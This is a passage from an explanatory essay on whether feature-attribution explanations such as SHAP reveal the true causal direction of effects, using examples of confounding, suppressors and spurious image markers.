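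In the third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every input. Oh and Jin point out that two systems can produce the same outputs through different internal processes, so even this model might work differently from the phenomenon.

This last case matters less for direction than for mechanism. Two models that give the same output for every input also respond identically when an input changes, even if they work differently inside. If a model correctly predicted what would happen after each change to an input, its output would move in the right direction even if its mechanism were wrong. The breakfast example is a bigger problem for claims about direction, because a model can give the exact probability of diabetes for every patient the clinic will ever see and still make carbohydrates look protective.

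One possible reply is to build causal knowledge into the model so that it can only represent the right structure. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the phenomenon, but they note that the structure came from the assumption, not the explanation. Likewise, the directions in the bladder-cancer model came from the monotone constraints imposed on it.

Oh and Jin still allow explanations to suggest how a phenomenon might work. They think even a suggestion needs some outside support, but that it has enough if researchers can test it against the phenomenon, as they can with many claims about direction. Carriero and colleagues also accept explanations for generating hypotheses, exploring data and auditing models.

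There is a good case for this use. SHAP's directions were usually right in the 81 simulated datasets described earlier, where the models had every relevant input. A wrong direction can be useful too. After seeing the strange result for bugs, the subscription company's analysts talked to colleagues and learned that customers differed in how much they needed the product. In the X-ray study, researchers noticed the markers in maps of the important image regions, then confirmed the problem by swapping the markers.

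Both discoveries began with a result that looked odd, so a suppressor with a believable direction would be hard to spot. Clark and colleagues warn that hypotheses based on suppressors waste researchers' time. The subscription example also has a wrong but believable direction, although the cause is confounding. It seems plausible that customers renew more when the company spends more on ads, so the company could easily raise its ad budget and discover the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.
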